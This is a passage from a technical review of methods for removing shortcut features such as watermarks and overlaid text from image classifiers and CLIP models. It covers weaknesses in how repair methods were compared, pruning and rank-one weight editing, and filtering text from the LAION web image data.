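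On Follicles, distillation led last-layer retraining by only 1.2 points in average group accuracy, which is too small a lead to say which is better. The worst-group percentages are consistent with test groups of about 25 images, and in a group that small, one image changes that average by about a point.

### How the design affected the ranking

Bender is an author of both the 2026 comparison and the distillation method. The comparison used the method's default settings almost unchanged, but he and his colleagues had already worked with several of the datasets, so the defaults may suit those datasets unusually well. The comparison is also not an independent replication, because its symmetric and Follicles results for Group DRO, projective ClArC and distillation are identical to those Bender and colleagues published in 2025. But the figures for last-layer retraining changed from 71.9% to 63.2%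 on Camelyon17 and from 73.3% to 82.7% on Follicles, which suggests that such results are unstable.

A more serious concern is that Delzer and Bender used a second network as the teacher instead of a human, and trained it on data with equal groups. The teacher could therefore pass on what it had learned from rare-group images that the other repairs never had. In 2023, Bender and colleagues acknowledged that such a teacher is unsuitable in practice, because anyone with the balanced data should train the classifier on it directly. In 2025 they argued that distillation was at a disadvantage, since the other repairs received perfect group labels. But the teacher supplies correct labels for new images, which group labels can't do because they only describe existing ones.

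Some evidence suggests that a person can replace the teacher network. On Squares with a weaker correlation, a human teacher also improved the classifier, though less than the teacher network. A teacher that answered at random reduced the classifier to chance, so the extra images alone do not explain the benefit. But in the 2026 study, a person would have had to judge about 4,000 counterfactuals per dataset, and tissue slides would have required an expert. The 2023 paper proposes a quicker method that groups similar changes in a plot, so that the expert can reject a whole cluster at once.

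The design also put last-layer retraining at a disadvantage. This repair works best on images that the network has not trained on, but holding some back would have left less training data for the starting network that all five repairs shared. Delzer and Bender therefore reused eight training images per group. In most cases the network already classified all 32 images correctly, so the loss was close to zero and provided little signal for changing the last layer. Unlike Kirichenko and colleagues, they also used no penalty on the weights.

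Delzer and Bender name Follicles as the only dataset where the network had not already fitted the training images almost perfectly, but their accuracy figures show that the symmetric smiling faces were another exception. There, the starting network correctly classified only one of the eight training images in its worst group, and last-layer retraining raised worst-group test accuracy from 7.3% to 34.1%. However, last-layer retraining also helped on asymmetric Squares, where the starting network had fitted every training image, so a low starting loss cannot explain all of the weak results. Nguyen found that refitting the last layer could reduce bias with only seven held-out images in the rarest group. This suggests that reusing training images may have hurt the method more than the small number of images did, although Nguyen's networks had learned their features from more data.

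Group DRO may have had a similar problem. It normally trains a network from scratch, but here it started with one that often already fitted all its training images. Training the networks from random weights probably made the task harder too. When Bender and colleagues instead fitted a linear classifier to features from UNI, a large pretrained network for tissue images, average group accuracy on symmetric Camelyon17 was 70.6% without repair, 73.6% with last-layer retraining and 75.2% with distillation. Distillation's lead was 1.6 points, down from almost seven with ResNet-18 in the same paper.

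### Choosing a model with two validation images per group

For every repair method except distillation, average group accuracy on the validation images determined the settings and the stopping point. In the symmetric datasets, a rare validation group had two images and a common one had 98. Getting one more image right in a rare group therefore raises that group's accuracy by 50 points and the average by 12.5, as much as getting 49 more right in a common group.

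Suppose the validation set has two images from a rare group. A repaired network that classifies only 30% of that group correctly has a 9% chance of getting both images right, since $0.3^2=0.09$. If an engineer tries 100 settings that all produce networks this poor, about nine of them will get both right. A network with 80% accuracy on the group does so only 64% of the time, so the engineer may choose one of the nine instead. The networks are all tested on the same two images, so their errors are not independent. If those images are unusually easy, most of the poor networks could get both right.

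The risk grows with the number of settings. Projective ClArC has 52 combinations of settings: 13 possible layers, two classes for fitting the artifact direction and two ways of computing it. Right Reason ClArC adds two more settings, the weight and form of its penalty. Group DRO required searching only five values of one setting, which may explain why its improvements were more consistent.

For blond hair in the asymmetric version, projection had its highest validation accuracy at layer 1 but its highest test accuracy at layer 6. More validation images in the rare groups did not always prevent such mismatches. On Follicles, the selected projection used the SVM direction and reached 76.6%. Using the difference of means with otherwise identical settings would have given 81.1%, more than Right Reason ClArC.

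*ShakyPrepend* (2026), a study of learning across many groups, recommends tuning by the overall loss when validation data are scarce, because the worst-group loss is too noisy. When the shortcut is strong, tuning by the overall loss would select the wrong network. On symmetric Squares, the unrepaired network classified 97.5% of the validation images correctly but only 51.1% of the balanced test images. Liu and colleagues had the same problem with JTT and with two other methods that use no group labels in training.

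Nguyen used every group-labelled image both to refit the last layer and to choose settings by worst-group accuracy, which avoided splitting such a small set. A strong penalty and the small size of the last layer limited overfitting. Feedback accuracy is another way to choose settings. In the 2023 experiments on blond hair with a brightness shift, it rose with accuracy on unbiased test images, while ordinary validation accuracy fell. However, it is only as reliable as the teacher and the generator.

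### Group labels from SpRAy

In practice, the groups may have no labels, so Delzer and Bender repeated the comparison with labels from SpRAy, which clusters attribution maps. The table gives average group accuracy with the correct labels, then with SpRAy's labels.

| Dataset | Last-layer retraining | Group DRO | Projective ClArC | Right Reason ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 52.1 / 52.1 | 61.3 / 64.2 | 78.6 / 76.1 | 79.6 / 86.8 |
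| Squares, asymmetric | 73.9 / 68.8 | 77.1 / 76.8 | 85.2 / 76.2 | 92.4 / 90.4 |
| Smiling faces, symmetric | 57.5 / 54.0 | 56.3 / 59.6 | 65.9 / 64.6 | 68.7 / 57.0 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 81.8 / 77.5 | 81.0 / 77.0 | 81.5 / 76.5 | 75.1 / 75.8 |
| Follicles | 82.7 / 76.1 | 79.2 / 73.5 | 76.6 / 78.3 | 79.8 / 68.8 |

SpRAy did not produce usable labels for the other four cases. The study's text says that the symmetric smiling faces were among them, but its tables contain results and label accuracies for that version and none for the asymmetric one. Delzer and Bender must therefore have left out the asymmetric version.

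Accuracy was usually lower with SpRAy's labels than with the correct ones, but wrong labels were only part of the reason. On symmetric Squares, SpRAy mislabelled about three of the 1,000 images, yet the worst-group accuracy of Right Reason ClArC rose from 53.6% with the correct labels to 75.2% with SpRAy's. On the symmetric smiling faces, only six of the 30 images that SpRAy assigned to "not smiling, bold watermark" belonged there, but Group DRO reached 40.8% in the worst group with these labels, compared with 4.8% with the correct ones. These increases are more likely to come from unreliable model selection than from any benefit of wrong labels.

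Right Reason ClArC lost almost 12 points on the same faces. Of the 20 repaired networks with the highest validation scores, one did nearly as well on the test images as the best network trained with correct labels. The artifact direction was therefore still usable, and the researchers chose the wrong network because of the mislabelled validation images.

Even these labels took a lot of manual work. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable groups, so Delzer and Bender plotted the attribution maps as points and outlined the clusters by hand. They knew which shortcut to look for and doubt that someone without this knowledge could have obtained the same labels. SpRAy also found features they had not planned to study. On symmetric Camelyon17, it grouped images by a black bar that covered part of some slides from one hospital. By chance, the bar appeared only on healthy tissue, so the network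 could have used it as a second shortcut. The group accuracies would not have shown this, because the groups were defined only by hospital and diagnosis.

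## Editing a classifier's rules and pruning its units

All the repairs that Delzer and Bender compared involve further training, on existing or generated images. An engineer who has downloaded a network without its training data may have only a few suitable images, or none that show the artifact. Some repairs still work because they change the network directly. One changes how a layer processes a particular concept so that, for example, a written label has the same effect as blank paper. Others weaken or remove units that respond to the artifact. A unit is a single entry in a layer's activations or, in a convolutional layer, a map of how strongly one feature appears across the image.

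### A layer as a memory of keys and values

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021), in *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, adapted a method that Bau and colleagues had developed for image generators. The method treats a layer as a memory that maps keys to values. The key $k$ is the vector the layer receives at one position in the image, and the value $v$ is the vector it passes on, so $v=Wk$ for a linear layer with weights $W$. If $k^*$ is the key for a snow-covered road and $v^*$ is the value for an ordinary road, the method searches for new weights $W'$ with $W'k^*=v^*$, so that the later layers receive the same input from a snowy road as from a clear one.

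Many choices of $W'$ satisfy this equation, and most would also disturb other concepts. The best choice changes the layer's output for other keys $k_d$ as little as possible. For a linear layer, minimising $\sum_d\lVert(W'-W)k_d\rVert^2$ gives

$$W'=W+\frac{(v^*-Wk^*)(C^{-1}k^*)^\top}{k^{*\top}C^{-1}k^*},\qquad C=\sum_d k_dk_d^\top.$$

The added matrix is the product of one column and one row, so this is a rank-one update, and it can move outputs only along the direction $v^*-Wk^*$. The matrix $C$ records which directions are common among the other keys, and its inverse reduces the edit's effect along them. For example, suppose $k^*=(1,1)$ and the other keys vary mostly along the first coordinate, so that $C$ is diagonal with entries 9 and 1. The edit moves the output for $k^*$ by the full amount and the output for the common key $(1,0)$ by 10% of it. Without $C$, the output for $(1,0)$ would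 move by 50%.

A concept usually covers several positions in an image, and the layer may not be linear. Santurkar and colleagues therefore search numerically for a vector $\Lambda$:

$$\min_\Lambda\sum_{(i,j)\in S}\big\lVert v^*_{ij}-f(k^*_{ij};W')\big\rVert\quad\text{with}\quad W'=W+\Lambda(C^{-1}d)^\top.$$

Here $S$ is the set of positions showing the concept, $f$ is the layer, and $d$ is the main direction of the keys at those positions. The keys and values come from what the researchers call an exemplar, which is an original image paired with a copy in which they have changed the concept. The keys come from the altered copy, just before the layer, and the values come from the original, just after it. The edit uses no class labels.

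### Snowy roads and the word "iPod"

In the first test, Santurkar and colleagues replaced the road in one picture of a police van with a snow texture and used this single exemplar to edit a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet. They tested the edited network on real photographs of other road-related classes in snow, such as school buses and fire trucks, with about 20 photographs per class. The edit lowered the error rate across several classes, whereas fine-tuning on the same exemplar did not help. The edit also reduced accuracy on 246 ImageNet test images containing snow from 92.27% to 91.05%, or three fewer correct classifications.

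The second test involved a shortcut in CLIP. Words in a picture often help to match it with its caption, so CLIP has learned to read them. Goh and colleagues had discovered that a piece of paper with "iPod" written on it makes CLIP classify various objects as iPods, which is called a typographic attack. Santurkar and colleagues reproduced the attack with six household objects, including a mug and a wine bottle. CLIP classified the objects correctly when the paper was blank, so the word caused the errors.

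They then edited CLIP so that the keys for "iPod" produced the values for a white area. One version used a photograph of a teapot with a handwritten label as the exemplar, and another used a picture of a can opener with the word typed on it. Both edits corrected all the errors without substantially reducing accuracy on ordinary images. Fine-tuning only the edited layer corrected some of the errors. Fine-tuning the later layers as well corrected most of them, but the network then associated "iPod" with teapots and became much worse at recognising real iPods. Correcting every error with a single exemplar is impressive, but the result covers only one word on six objects. Making CLIP ignore all writing would require an edit that covers far more keys.

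A larger test used an image-processing program to change concepts throughout ImageNet and the scene dataset Places-365, for example by turning every wheel into a wooden one. The exemplars came from one class, such as cars, and the test included other classes with wheels. With three exemplars, editing often corrected more than 20% of the errors that the change had caused in those other classes. Fine-tuning corrected errors in the class used for training but usually added errors in the others. Removing the rank-one restriction made the edits considerably worse, presumably because the layer could then overfit the few exemplars.

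These edits needed more data than the exemplars alone. For each concept, Santurkar and colleagues used 30% of the altered images to choose the layer and training settings, and they took the settings for the snow and "iPod" tests from that larger study. They also excluded settings that lowered overall accuracy by more than 0.25 points. An engineer with one exemplar and no validation images would have to rely on their settings. The choice of concept also requires care, because treating snow as road is useful for recognising vehicles but could reduce accuracy on classes that depend on snow.

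### Weakening units that approved images do not use

Rule editing requires someone to know the artifact and create an example of it. In *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks*, Linhardt, Müller and Montavon (2023) consider an engineer who has a small set of clean images and doesn't know which artifact the network might have learned. The network classifies these images correctly, and its attribution maps look reasonable. The paper's method, Explanation-Guided Exposure Minimization (EGEM), keeps what the network uses on these images and weakens everything else.

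Attribution methods such as layer-wise relevance propagation can assign a contribution to each connection between two units. In the simplest form, this contribution is $a_iw_{ij}d_j$, where $a_i$ is the activation of unit $i$, $w_{ij}$ is the weight connecting it to unit $j$ in the next layer, and $d_j$ describes how unit $j$ affects the output. EGEM chooses new weights by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(a_iw_{ij}d_j-a_iw_{ij}^{\text{old}}d_j\big)^2+\lambda\big(w_{ij}d_j\big)^2\Big]$$

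for every connection, averaged over the approved images. The first term keeps the explanations as they were. The second penalises the network's exposure to unit $i$, meaning how strongly it would respond if that unit became active. It does not contain $a_i$, so it also applies to units that are silent on every approved image.

Treating $d_j$ as fixed and setting the derivative with respect to $w_{ij}$ to zero gives

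$$(w_{ij}-w_{ij}^{\text{old}})\,\mathbb{E}[a_i^2d_j^2]+\lambda w_{ij}\,\mathbb{E}[d_j^2]=0.$$

If $a_i$ and $d_j$ are independent, the average of their product splits into $\mathbb{E}[a_i^2]\,\mathbb{E}[d_j^2]$, and $d_j$ cancels:

$$w_{ij}=c_iw_{ij}^{\text{old}},\qquad c_i=\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i^2]}{\mathbb{E}[a_i^2]+\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda=0.1$, a unit whose average squared activation is 0.9 keeps 90% of its influence. A unit with an average of 0.001 keeps about 1%, and a unit that never activates keeps none. If a watermark activates a unit that is inactive on clean images, EGEM removes that unit's influence even if no one has seen a watermark.

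But a unit that responds to both watermarks and lesions would survive. A second version, PCA-EGEM, therefore shrinks directions instead of single units. Principal component analysis (PCA) ranks directions by how much the activations of the approved images vary along them, and the same formula then weakens the directions with little variation. ClArC's projection removes one direction that someone has identified as the artifact, while PCA-EGEM weakens all the low-variation directions, whatever they represent.

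### Results without any artifact images

Linhardt and colleagues refined each network with 700 correctly classified images per class, repeating images for classes that had fewer. They then tested it on clean images and on the same images with the artifact added to every class. Because they had no artifact images for tuning, they chose the strongest pruning that lowered accuracy on clean validation images by no more than 5%.

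In a training set of handwritten digits, 70% of the eights had a three-pixel mark in the corner. Adding the mark to every test image reduced the original network's accuracy by about 30%. After EGEM or PCA-EGEM, the mark had almost no effect, and accuracy stayed within four points of the original network's accuracy on clean digits.

The coloured patches in ISIC 2019 were harder to deal with, and no method removed their effect completely. Only PCA-EGEM raised accuracy on patched images by more than ten points, and it kept its accuracy on clean ones. Fine-tuning the whole network on patch-free images improved accuracy on clean lesions but left accuracy on patched ones almost unchanged. As with the retrained classifier of Nauta and colleagues, training without patches was not enough to make the network ignore them.

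For the ImageNet watermark, the researchers tested "carton" against "crate", "envelope" and "packet" in separate two-class tasks. PCA-EGEM gave the highest accuracy on watermarked images except in the envelope task, where fine-tuning did better. None of the repairs helped with a grey frame that surrounds about 3% of the mountain bike pictures in the training data. The frame had caused little harm, so the loss of useful features probably outweighed the benefit.

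The method also worked on text. A classifier of film reviews had learned that a particular closing sentence meant a positive review, and appending the sentence to every test review reduced its accuracy from 92.4% to 50%, which is chance. After PCA-EGEM, accuracy was 90.1% without the sentence and 88.8% with it.

EGEM can only reduce the network's sensitivity, so unlike retraining, it cannot introduce a new shortcut from the small clean sample. It also cannot remove an old shortcut that occurs in that sample. If the engineer overlooks rulers in some of the approved lesion images, the ruler units will be active and keep much of their influence.

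### When the clean sample is narrow

EGEM treats a useful feature missing from the sample the same way as an artifact. With as few as 25 images per class, refinement still made most networks more robust to the artifact, but accuracy on clean images tended to fall because the sample didn't cover all the features the networks needed. If a clinic's approved images showed only light skin, units that help to recognise lesions on dark skin would be nearly inactive on them, and pruning would weaken those units. Validation images from the same clinic would not reveal the damage, so the 5% limit would not prevent it.

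Linhardt and colleagues used pruning to refine a classifier of blond hair on CelebA. They used pictures of 200 blond and 200 non-blond people, chosen because the attribution maps highlighted the hair. The original network used shirt collars as evidence against blond hair, and the refined network did so much less. The refined network recognized more of the blond men and blond people wearing neckties, whom the original had often missed. But it recognized fewer of the blond people who wore hats or appeared in blurry pictures. When the hair is hard to see, the network may have only weaker clues elsewhere in the picture, and pruning had removed some of them.

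In *Pruning Clever-Hans strategies*, the researchers' institute, BIFOLD in Berlin, lists avoiding such damage to useful neurons as a goal for future work. Until this is possible, the size of the clean sample matters less than whether it includes the unusual cases the network will encounter in use.

### Shortcuts inherited from pre-trained networks

Many engineers download a network trained on ImageNet and fit only a new last layer for their own task. The features they inherit can include an artifact that never appears in their own data. Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023), in *Mark My Words*, measured how common this is for watermarks. They took 998 ImageNet pictures and made copies with seven random characters from one of four scripts: Chinese, Latin, Hindi or Arabic numerals. For 20 pre-trained networks, they calculated how well each class score and each feature in the layer before the class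 scores separated the watermarked pictures from the originals. They used the AUC, $A$, and defined a unit's sensitivity as

$$d=\max(A,1-A),$$

so that a unit that a watermark switches off counts as much as one that it switches on.

Chinese characters affected many classes besides "carton", including "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe". In GoogLeNet, up to 285 of the 1,000 class scores were sensitive to them. The other scripts had a weaker effect, mostly on classes such as "web site" and "book jacket", where text is a legitimate clue. These figures measure changes in scores, not errors, since a watermark can raise the score for "broom" and still leave it below the score for the correct class.

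Bykov and colleagues' repair leaves out the most sensitive features when fitting the new last layer. They tested it on DenseNet-161 with Caltech-256, a set of object photographs. Leaving out the most sensitive 0.5% of features made the new class scores respond much less to Chinese characters. Leaving out up to 10% reduced the response further without significantly lowering accuracy. This is one of the easiest repairs to carry out, because it needs only pasted watermarks and a new last layer. They did not report how many watermarked images the classifier got wrong before and after the repair.

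Networks trained without class labels can pass on shortcuts too. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) examined four of them in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*. CLIP and PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on medical images, learn to match pictures with captions. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to give similar activations to two differently cropped and coloured versions of the same picture. The researchers used attribution maps to show which parts of two pictures make a network treat them as similar. PubMedCLIP treated pairs of COVID-19 radiographs as similar because of text printed on them, and CLIP treated two pictures of garbage trucks as similar because of a logo in the corner.

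A COVID-19 classifier built on PubMedCLIP reached 88.6% accuracy on a test set with equal numbers of positive and negative images. It classified every NIH image correctly but misclassified 40% of the negative images (about 10 of 25) from the more varied collection that had also supplied the positive images. With so few images the exact rate is uncertain, but the difference between the two sources is hard to explain by chance.

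The next table gives the accuracy of classifiers built on the general-purpose networks. One task was to distinguish eight kinds of truck, and the other, 16 kinds of fish. The researchers added a logo to all the truck pictures. For the fish, they kept only pictures with people in them and rebalanced the classes.

| Network | Trucks, original | Trucks, with logo | Fish, original | Fish, with people |
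|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| CLIP, text-responsive units removed | 85.2% | 85.0% | – | – |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Trained with class labels | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% |

Removing the early-layer feature maps that responded most to text restored nearly all the accuracy that CLIP had lost to the logo. Kauffmann and colleagues argue that such shortcuts come less from the data than from the training method. Text in a picture helps CLIP match it to its caption, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins can often match two crops of a picture by the person in its centre. This is plausible, but CLIP was also trained on different pictures from the other two models, so its results do not separate the effect of the training method from that of the data.

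They recommend repairing the pre-trained network itself, because every classifier built on it then benefits. But removing text units can harm classifiers that need text, as can projecting out a text direction. The researchers tested the repaired CLIP only on the truck task and did not report a repaired version of PubMedCLIP.

Their other example is a program that detects manufacturing defects by comparing each picture with pictures of faultless products. The program relied partly on very fine detail. When they switched to a resizing method that smooths such detail, the program missed 26% of defects, up from 4%, even though the pictures were better. Blurring every input picture to remove fine detail raised the F1 score under the new resizing from 0.80 to 0.93.

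### Switching off the parts of CLIP that read

Later work on typographic attacks removes CLIP's ability to read text in a more targeted way. The larger CLIP models are Vision Transformers, which represent each square of the picture as a vector. An additional vector, the class token, collects information for the final prediction. Attention heads carry information from the squares to this token, and each head gives every square a weight that determines how much that square contributes.

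In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) first located where the network processes written words. They overlaid the name of a wrong class on ImageNet pictures and trained linear classifiers on the class token after every layer. Information about the object built up gradually, whereas information about the written word appeared abruptly in the second half of the network. They then pasted text at the bottom of 10,000 photographs and scored each attention head by how much of its attention to the image patches fell on the text.

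They switched off heads one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring, by setting each head's contribution to the class token to zero. They kept a head switched off only if this improved accuracy on pictures with misleading text. They stopped when accuracy on ordinary pictures had fallen by one point or when ten heads in a row had brought no improvement. The procedure needs labelled pictures to measure accuracy but no training.

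Hufe and colleagues' method switched off at most 10.1% of a model's attention heads. Accuracy on images containing misleading text, drawn from 100 ImageNet classes, rose by up to 22.06 points. On ordinary images, accuracy nearly always changed by no more than one point, although one model lost 1.74 points on aircraft and 1.17 on food. They also report that the method substantially reduced the influence of written text on a model for diagnosing skin lesions.

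To test whether these heads cause the errors, they changed how much attention the heads gave to the class token instead of the squares. The more attention went to the token, the less the written word affected the prediction. This is stronger evidence than the attention scores alone, since a head can attend to text without passing on the text's content.

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, choose which attention heads to suppress without using class labels. They train a small network to split each head's output into many concepts, few of which are active at once, and give each concept two scores. The first is the average similarity of the pictures that activate it. Pictures that share only a word can show anything, unlike pictures of Siamese cats, so a low score suggests that the concept responds to text. The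 second measures how much the concept depends on squares of the image that contain inserted text. The method still requires someone to know that text is the problem.

Another method shifts attention from image patches to the class token in the attention heads that respond most to text. Across five CLIP models and four benchmarks, this improved accuracy under typographic attack by up to 46.9% and lowered accuracy on ordinary images by at most about 1%. The 46.9% figure is not directly comparable with Dyslexify's 22.06 points because the models and benchmarks differ.

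A refined version suppresses a head only when its output is unusually large. If $\varphi_i(x)$ is the size of head $i$'s contribution for picture $x$, and $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are its mean and standard deviation on pictures without text, the condition is

$$\frac{\varphi_i(x)-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}>\theta.$$

For example, with a mean of 2, a standard deviation of 0.5 and $\theta=2$, the repair acts only when the contribution exceeds 3. This threshold almost eliminated the loss on ordinary pictures. The approach is similar to the conditional projection of Bareeva and colleagues, but it uses each head as its own detector.

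Both methods deliberately remove some of CLIP's ability to read text. Accuracy on aircraft or food photographs is a poor measure of how much of that ability remains, and a user who searches for street signs would notice the loss more than one who classifies birds. Hufe and colleagues recommend their models for applications where manipulation through text is a greater risk than the loss of text recognition.

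### Does an artifact have its own units?

Pruning a unit is harmless only if the network needs it for nothing else. Linhardt and colleagues tested this assumption on handwritten digits with four different shortcuts: the corner mark, blur, a colour shift and the removal of the digit's lower part. For each one, they measured how the activations $a$ in a layer changed when they added the artifact, and calculated

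$$\frac{\lVert a_{\text{artifact}}-a\rVert_2}{\lVert a_{\text{artifact}}-a\rVert_1}.$$

The ratio is 1 if only one unit changes. If 100 units change equally, it is 0.1.

The change was most concentrated for the corner mark, the only shortcut that EGEM, which prunes single units, removed well. EGEM lowered accuracy with the other three. PCA-EGEM worked consistently for all four, so the clean and artifact-related activity was easier to separate by direction than by unit. These networks were small and trained on simple images. On skin lesions, even PCA-EGEM left part of the patches' effect.

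In CLIP, different attention heads seem to process written text and other visual content, but the separation is incomplete. Liu and colleagues intervene only on the most extreme heads and leave intermediate ones unassigned, because forcing every head into one of two categories would misdescribe them. Bykov and colleagues' results also suggest incomplete separation, since leaving out a few features removed much of the response to watermarks, but leaving out more reduced it further.

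In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, Chen, Li and Peng (2026) trained a separate network to express a Vision Transformer's computations through thousands of sparse concepts, because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. To test the concepts, they replaced the ten most important to a class with their average values. CLIP's accuracy on 50 ImageNet classes fell from 60% to 22%, while replacing random concepts did no harm. The accuracy of DINO, a network trained without labels or captions, fell only from 76% to 62%, so how much a few concepts matter depends on the network. Intervening on the concepts behind a shortcut improved results on Waterbirds by 11.0% over earlier methods.

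## Watermarks and overlaid text in web-scale image corpora

Repairing CLIP after training requires finding the parts of the network that read text. Before training such a model, an engineer can instead filter the data, but the usual methods for small datasets do not work on web-scale datasets. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes a dataset of 5.85 billion links to web images, each paired with the image's alternative text. Labeling them all at one image per second, without a break, would take a person about 185 years. Even then, it would be unclear how to form groups, because the images have captions instead of classes.

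Artifacts are also harder to define in these corpora. The caption for an image of a book cover is often the title printed on the cover, and in that case reading the title is a correct way to match the image to its caption. Whether the printed text is a shortcut depends on whether the engineer wants the model only to recognise objects or also to read.

### The watermark score in LAION-5B

LAION, the non-profit that compiled the LAION-5B dataset, published a watermark score with every picture. The score is a detector's estimate of the probability that the picture has a watermark. In the dataset's announcement, Beaumont (2022) explains that LAION built the detector because watermarked pictures cause problems in training image generators. The detector's training set had 45,222 watermarked and 44,778 clean pictures. LAION found most of the watermarked ones by searching an earlier dataset for phrases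 such as "cat watermark". The clean ones included slides and memes, presumably to teach the detector that not all text is a watermark.

LAION left the watermarked pictures in the dataset, so users have to choose a threshold themselves. At 0.8, the detector flagged 6.1% of the pictures with English captions, 5.6% of those with captions in other languages and 4% of those whose language was unclear. LAION used this threshold for its "aesthetic" subsets of attractive pictures. According to Hugging Face's *stable diffusion* page, the developers of the image generator Stable Diffusion used a stricter threshold, training version 1-2 on pictures with a watermark score below 0.5.

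LAION could not say how accurate its watermark score was. Beaumont reports that the team tried to build a test set but could not agree on what counts as a watermark. Some people included small transparent text at the bottom of a picture and others did not. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, later checked 1,308 random LAION-5B pictures by hand and found watermarks in 13.45% of them. At a threshold of 0.5, the score caught 51% of the watermarked pictures, and only 34% of the pictures it flagged had a watermark. These figures imply that filtering at this threshold would discard about a fifth of all pictures, two thirds of them without a watermark, and would reduce the share of watermarked pictures only from 13.5% to about 8%.

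More recent detectors also do poorly on web pictures. Lee and colleagues tested four of them on a standard benchmark and on 955 pictures from CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion captioned web pictures. A fine-tuned YOLOv8, an object detector, had an F1 score of 96.7% on the benchmark and 46.8% on the CommonPool pictures. The highest F1 score any of the four achieved on the CommonPool pictures was 54.8%.

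Part of this drop occurs because only 11% of the pictures in the CommonPool sample have a watermark, compared with half of those in the benchmark. False alarms therefore make up a larger share of the pictures a detector flags in the CommonPool sample. For YOLOv8, this difference alone would have lowered precision, the share of flagged pictures that have a watermark, from 97% to about 83%, but precision fell to 43%. Lee and colleagues found that detectors tend to flag any picture with text in it.

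### Captions that repeat the picture's text

Text of any kind is far more common than watermarks. In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Lin, He and colleagues (2023) ran a text-recognition program on almost 2 billion images from the English part of LAION-5B and found text in 54.6% of them. In a third of all the images, at least one printed word also appeared in the caption. Lin and colleagues call these captions "parrot captions". On average, 15% of a caption's words were printed in the image, or 30% allowing for the program's misspellings.

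LAION's selection method probably raised these figures. Schuhmann and colleagues used OpenAI's CLIP to measure the similarity between each picture and its caption. They dropped English pairs below 0.28 and pairs in other languages below 0.26, which removed about 90% of the 50 billion candidates. But CLIP also gives a high similarity when the picture contains the caption's words. When Lin and colleagues erased the text from pictures by inpainting, the mean similarity fell from 0.336 to 0.297. Erasing the areas where other pictures had text lowered it only to 0.326, so most of the drop was due to the missing words. Some pictures must therefore have passed the filter because of their text.

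For comparison, Lin and colleagues examined CC12M, a dataset whose makers selected images by fixed rules, without CLIP. Text appeared in 37% of its images, and 6% of caption words were printed in the image. The two datasets also differ in other ways, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference comes from CLIP.

### Training with and without text

Lin and colleagues tested how this text affects a model by training CLIP models on different selections of 12 million LAION pairs. The table shows ImageNet accuracy and average performance on 38 tasks, in percent.

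| Training pictures | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ResNet-50, 38 tasks | ViT-B, ImageNet | ViT-B, 38 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 36.0 | 35.4 | 31.4 | 35.1 |
| None with text | 40.9 | 37.2 | 37.0 | 36.4 |
| All with text | 12.9 | 21.8 | 12.9 | 22.5 |

Leaving out pictures with text improved ImageNet accuracy by about five points, and training only on such pictures cost more than 18.

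The harm comes mostly from captions that repeat the text in the image. In a smaller experiment with 3 million pairs, Lin and colleagues chose images whose text shared no words with their captions. A ResNet-50 trained on these reached 19.3% on ImageNet, close to the 20.4% for a random selection. When every word of every caption was printed in the image, accuracy was 1.2%. A model can match such pairs from the printed words alone, without learning what the objects look like. These captions also tend to be shorter, which may account for some of the drop.

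These comparisons keep the number of training images equal, but in practice filtering also shrinks the dataset. Lin and colleagues removed every LAION image with detected text, then filtered for caption similarity, visual quality and duplicates, which left 107 million pairs, about 5% of the original. The model they trained on these pairs has little ability to recognize printed words. Its average similarity between a printed word and the same word as a caption was 0.163, compared with 0.317 for OpenAI's CLIP and 0.368 for OpenCLIP, an open version trained on the English part of LAION-5B.

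Its ImageNet accuracy was 52.6%, compared with 63.3% for OpenAI's model, trained on 400 million pairs, and 66.6% for OpenCLIP, trained on 2 billion. Lin and colleagues consider this high for a model without the bias towards text. They did not train a model on the same number of pictures that had passed the same quality filters but kept their text, so their results cannot separate the effect of removing text from the effect of having less data.

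### T-MARS: hiding the text before scoring a pair

Dropping every picture with text also loses many that would teach a model what objects look like. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *T-MARS*, sorted 500 LAION pairs by hand according to what in the picture matched the caption:

| What matches the caption | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Visual content, no text in the picture | 46.7% |
| Visual content, with unrelated text such as a website's name | 9.8% |
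| Both visual content and text | 19.1% |
| Text only, as on many book covers | 20.7% |
| Nothing | 3.7% |

About half of the pictures contained text, but more than half of those also showed something that the caption described. One example is a bottle with the word "vintage" on it and the caption "vintage wine". T-MARS, short for "text masking and re-scoring", is meant to keep the bottle and drop the book cover. It has four steps:

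1. A detection program outlines the areas that contain text. It doesn't need to read the words, which makes it about ten times cheaper than text recognition.
2. The method fills each area with the average colour of the surrounding pixels.
3. A pre-trained CLIP model computes the similarity between the masked picture and the original caption.
4. The method drops the pairs with the lowest similarity and trains a new model on the rest, using the original pictures with their text.

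If $m(i)$ is the masked version of picture $i$, $t$ is the caption, and $f$ and $g$ are the parts of CLIP that turn pictures and captions into vectors, the similarity is

$$s(i,t)=\frac{f(m(i))\cdot g(t)}{\lVert f(m(i))\rVert\,\lVert g(t)\rVert}.$$

Suppose the wine bottle scores 0.33 with its label visible and 0.30 with the label masked, while a book cover falls from 0.36 to 0.20. An ordinary similarity filter with a cut-off of 0.28 keeps both images and ranks the book cover higher, whereas T-MARS uses the masked scores and keeps only the bottle.

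Maini and colleagues tested the method on DataComp, a benchmark in which competitors choose training pairs from CommonPool and train a standard model on them. They used the small pool of 12.8 million pairs and the medium pool of 128 million, with a cut-off of 0.281. Text-Match, an earlier method, drops a picture if its text shares at least five consecutive characters with the caption. C-SSFT, another filter by Maini and colleagues, looks for mismatched captions. The table gives accuracy in percent.

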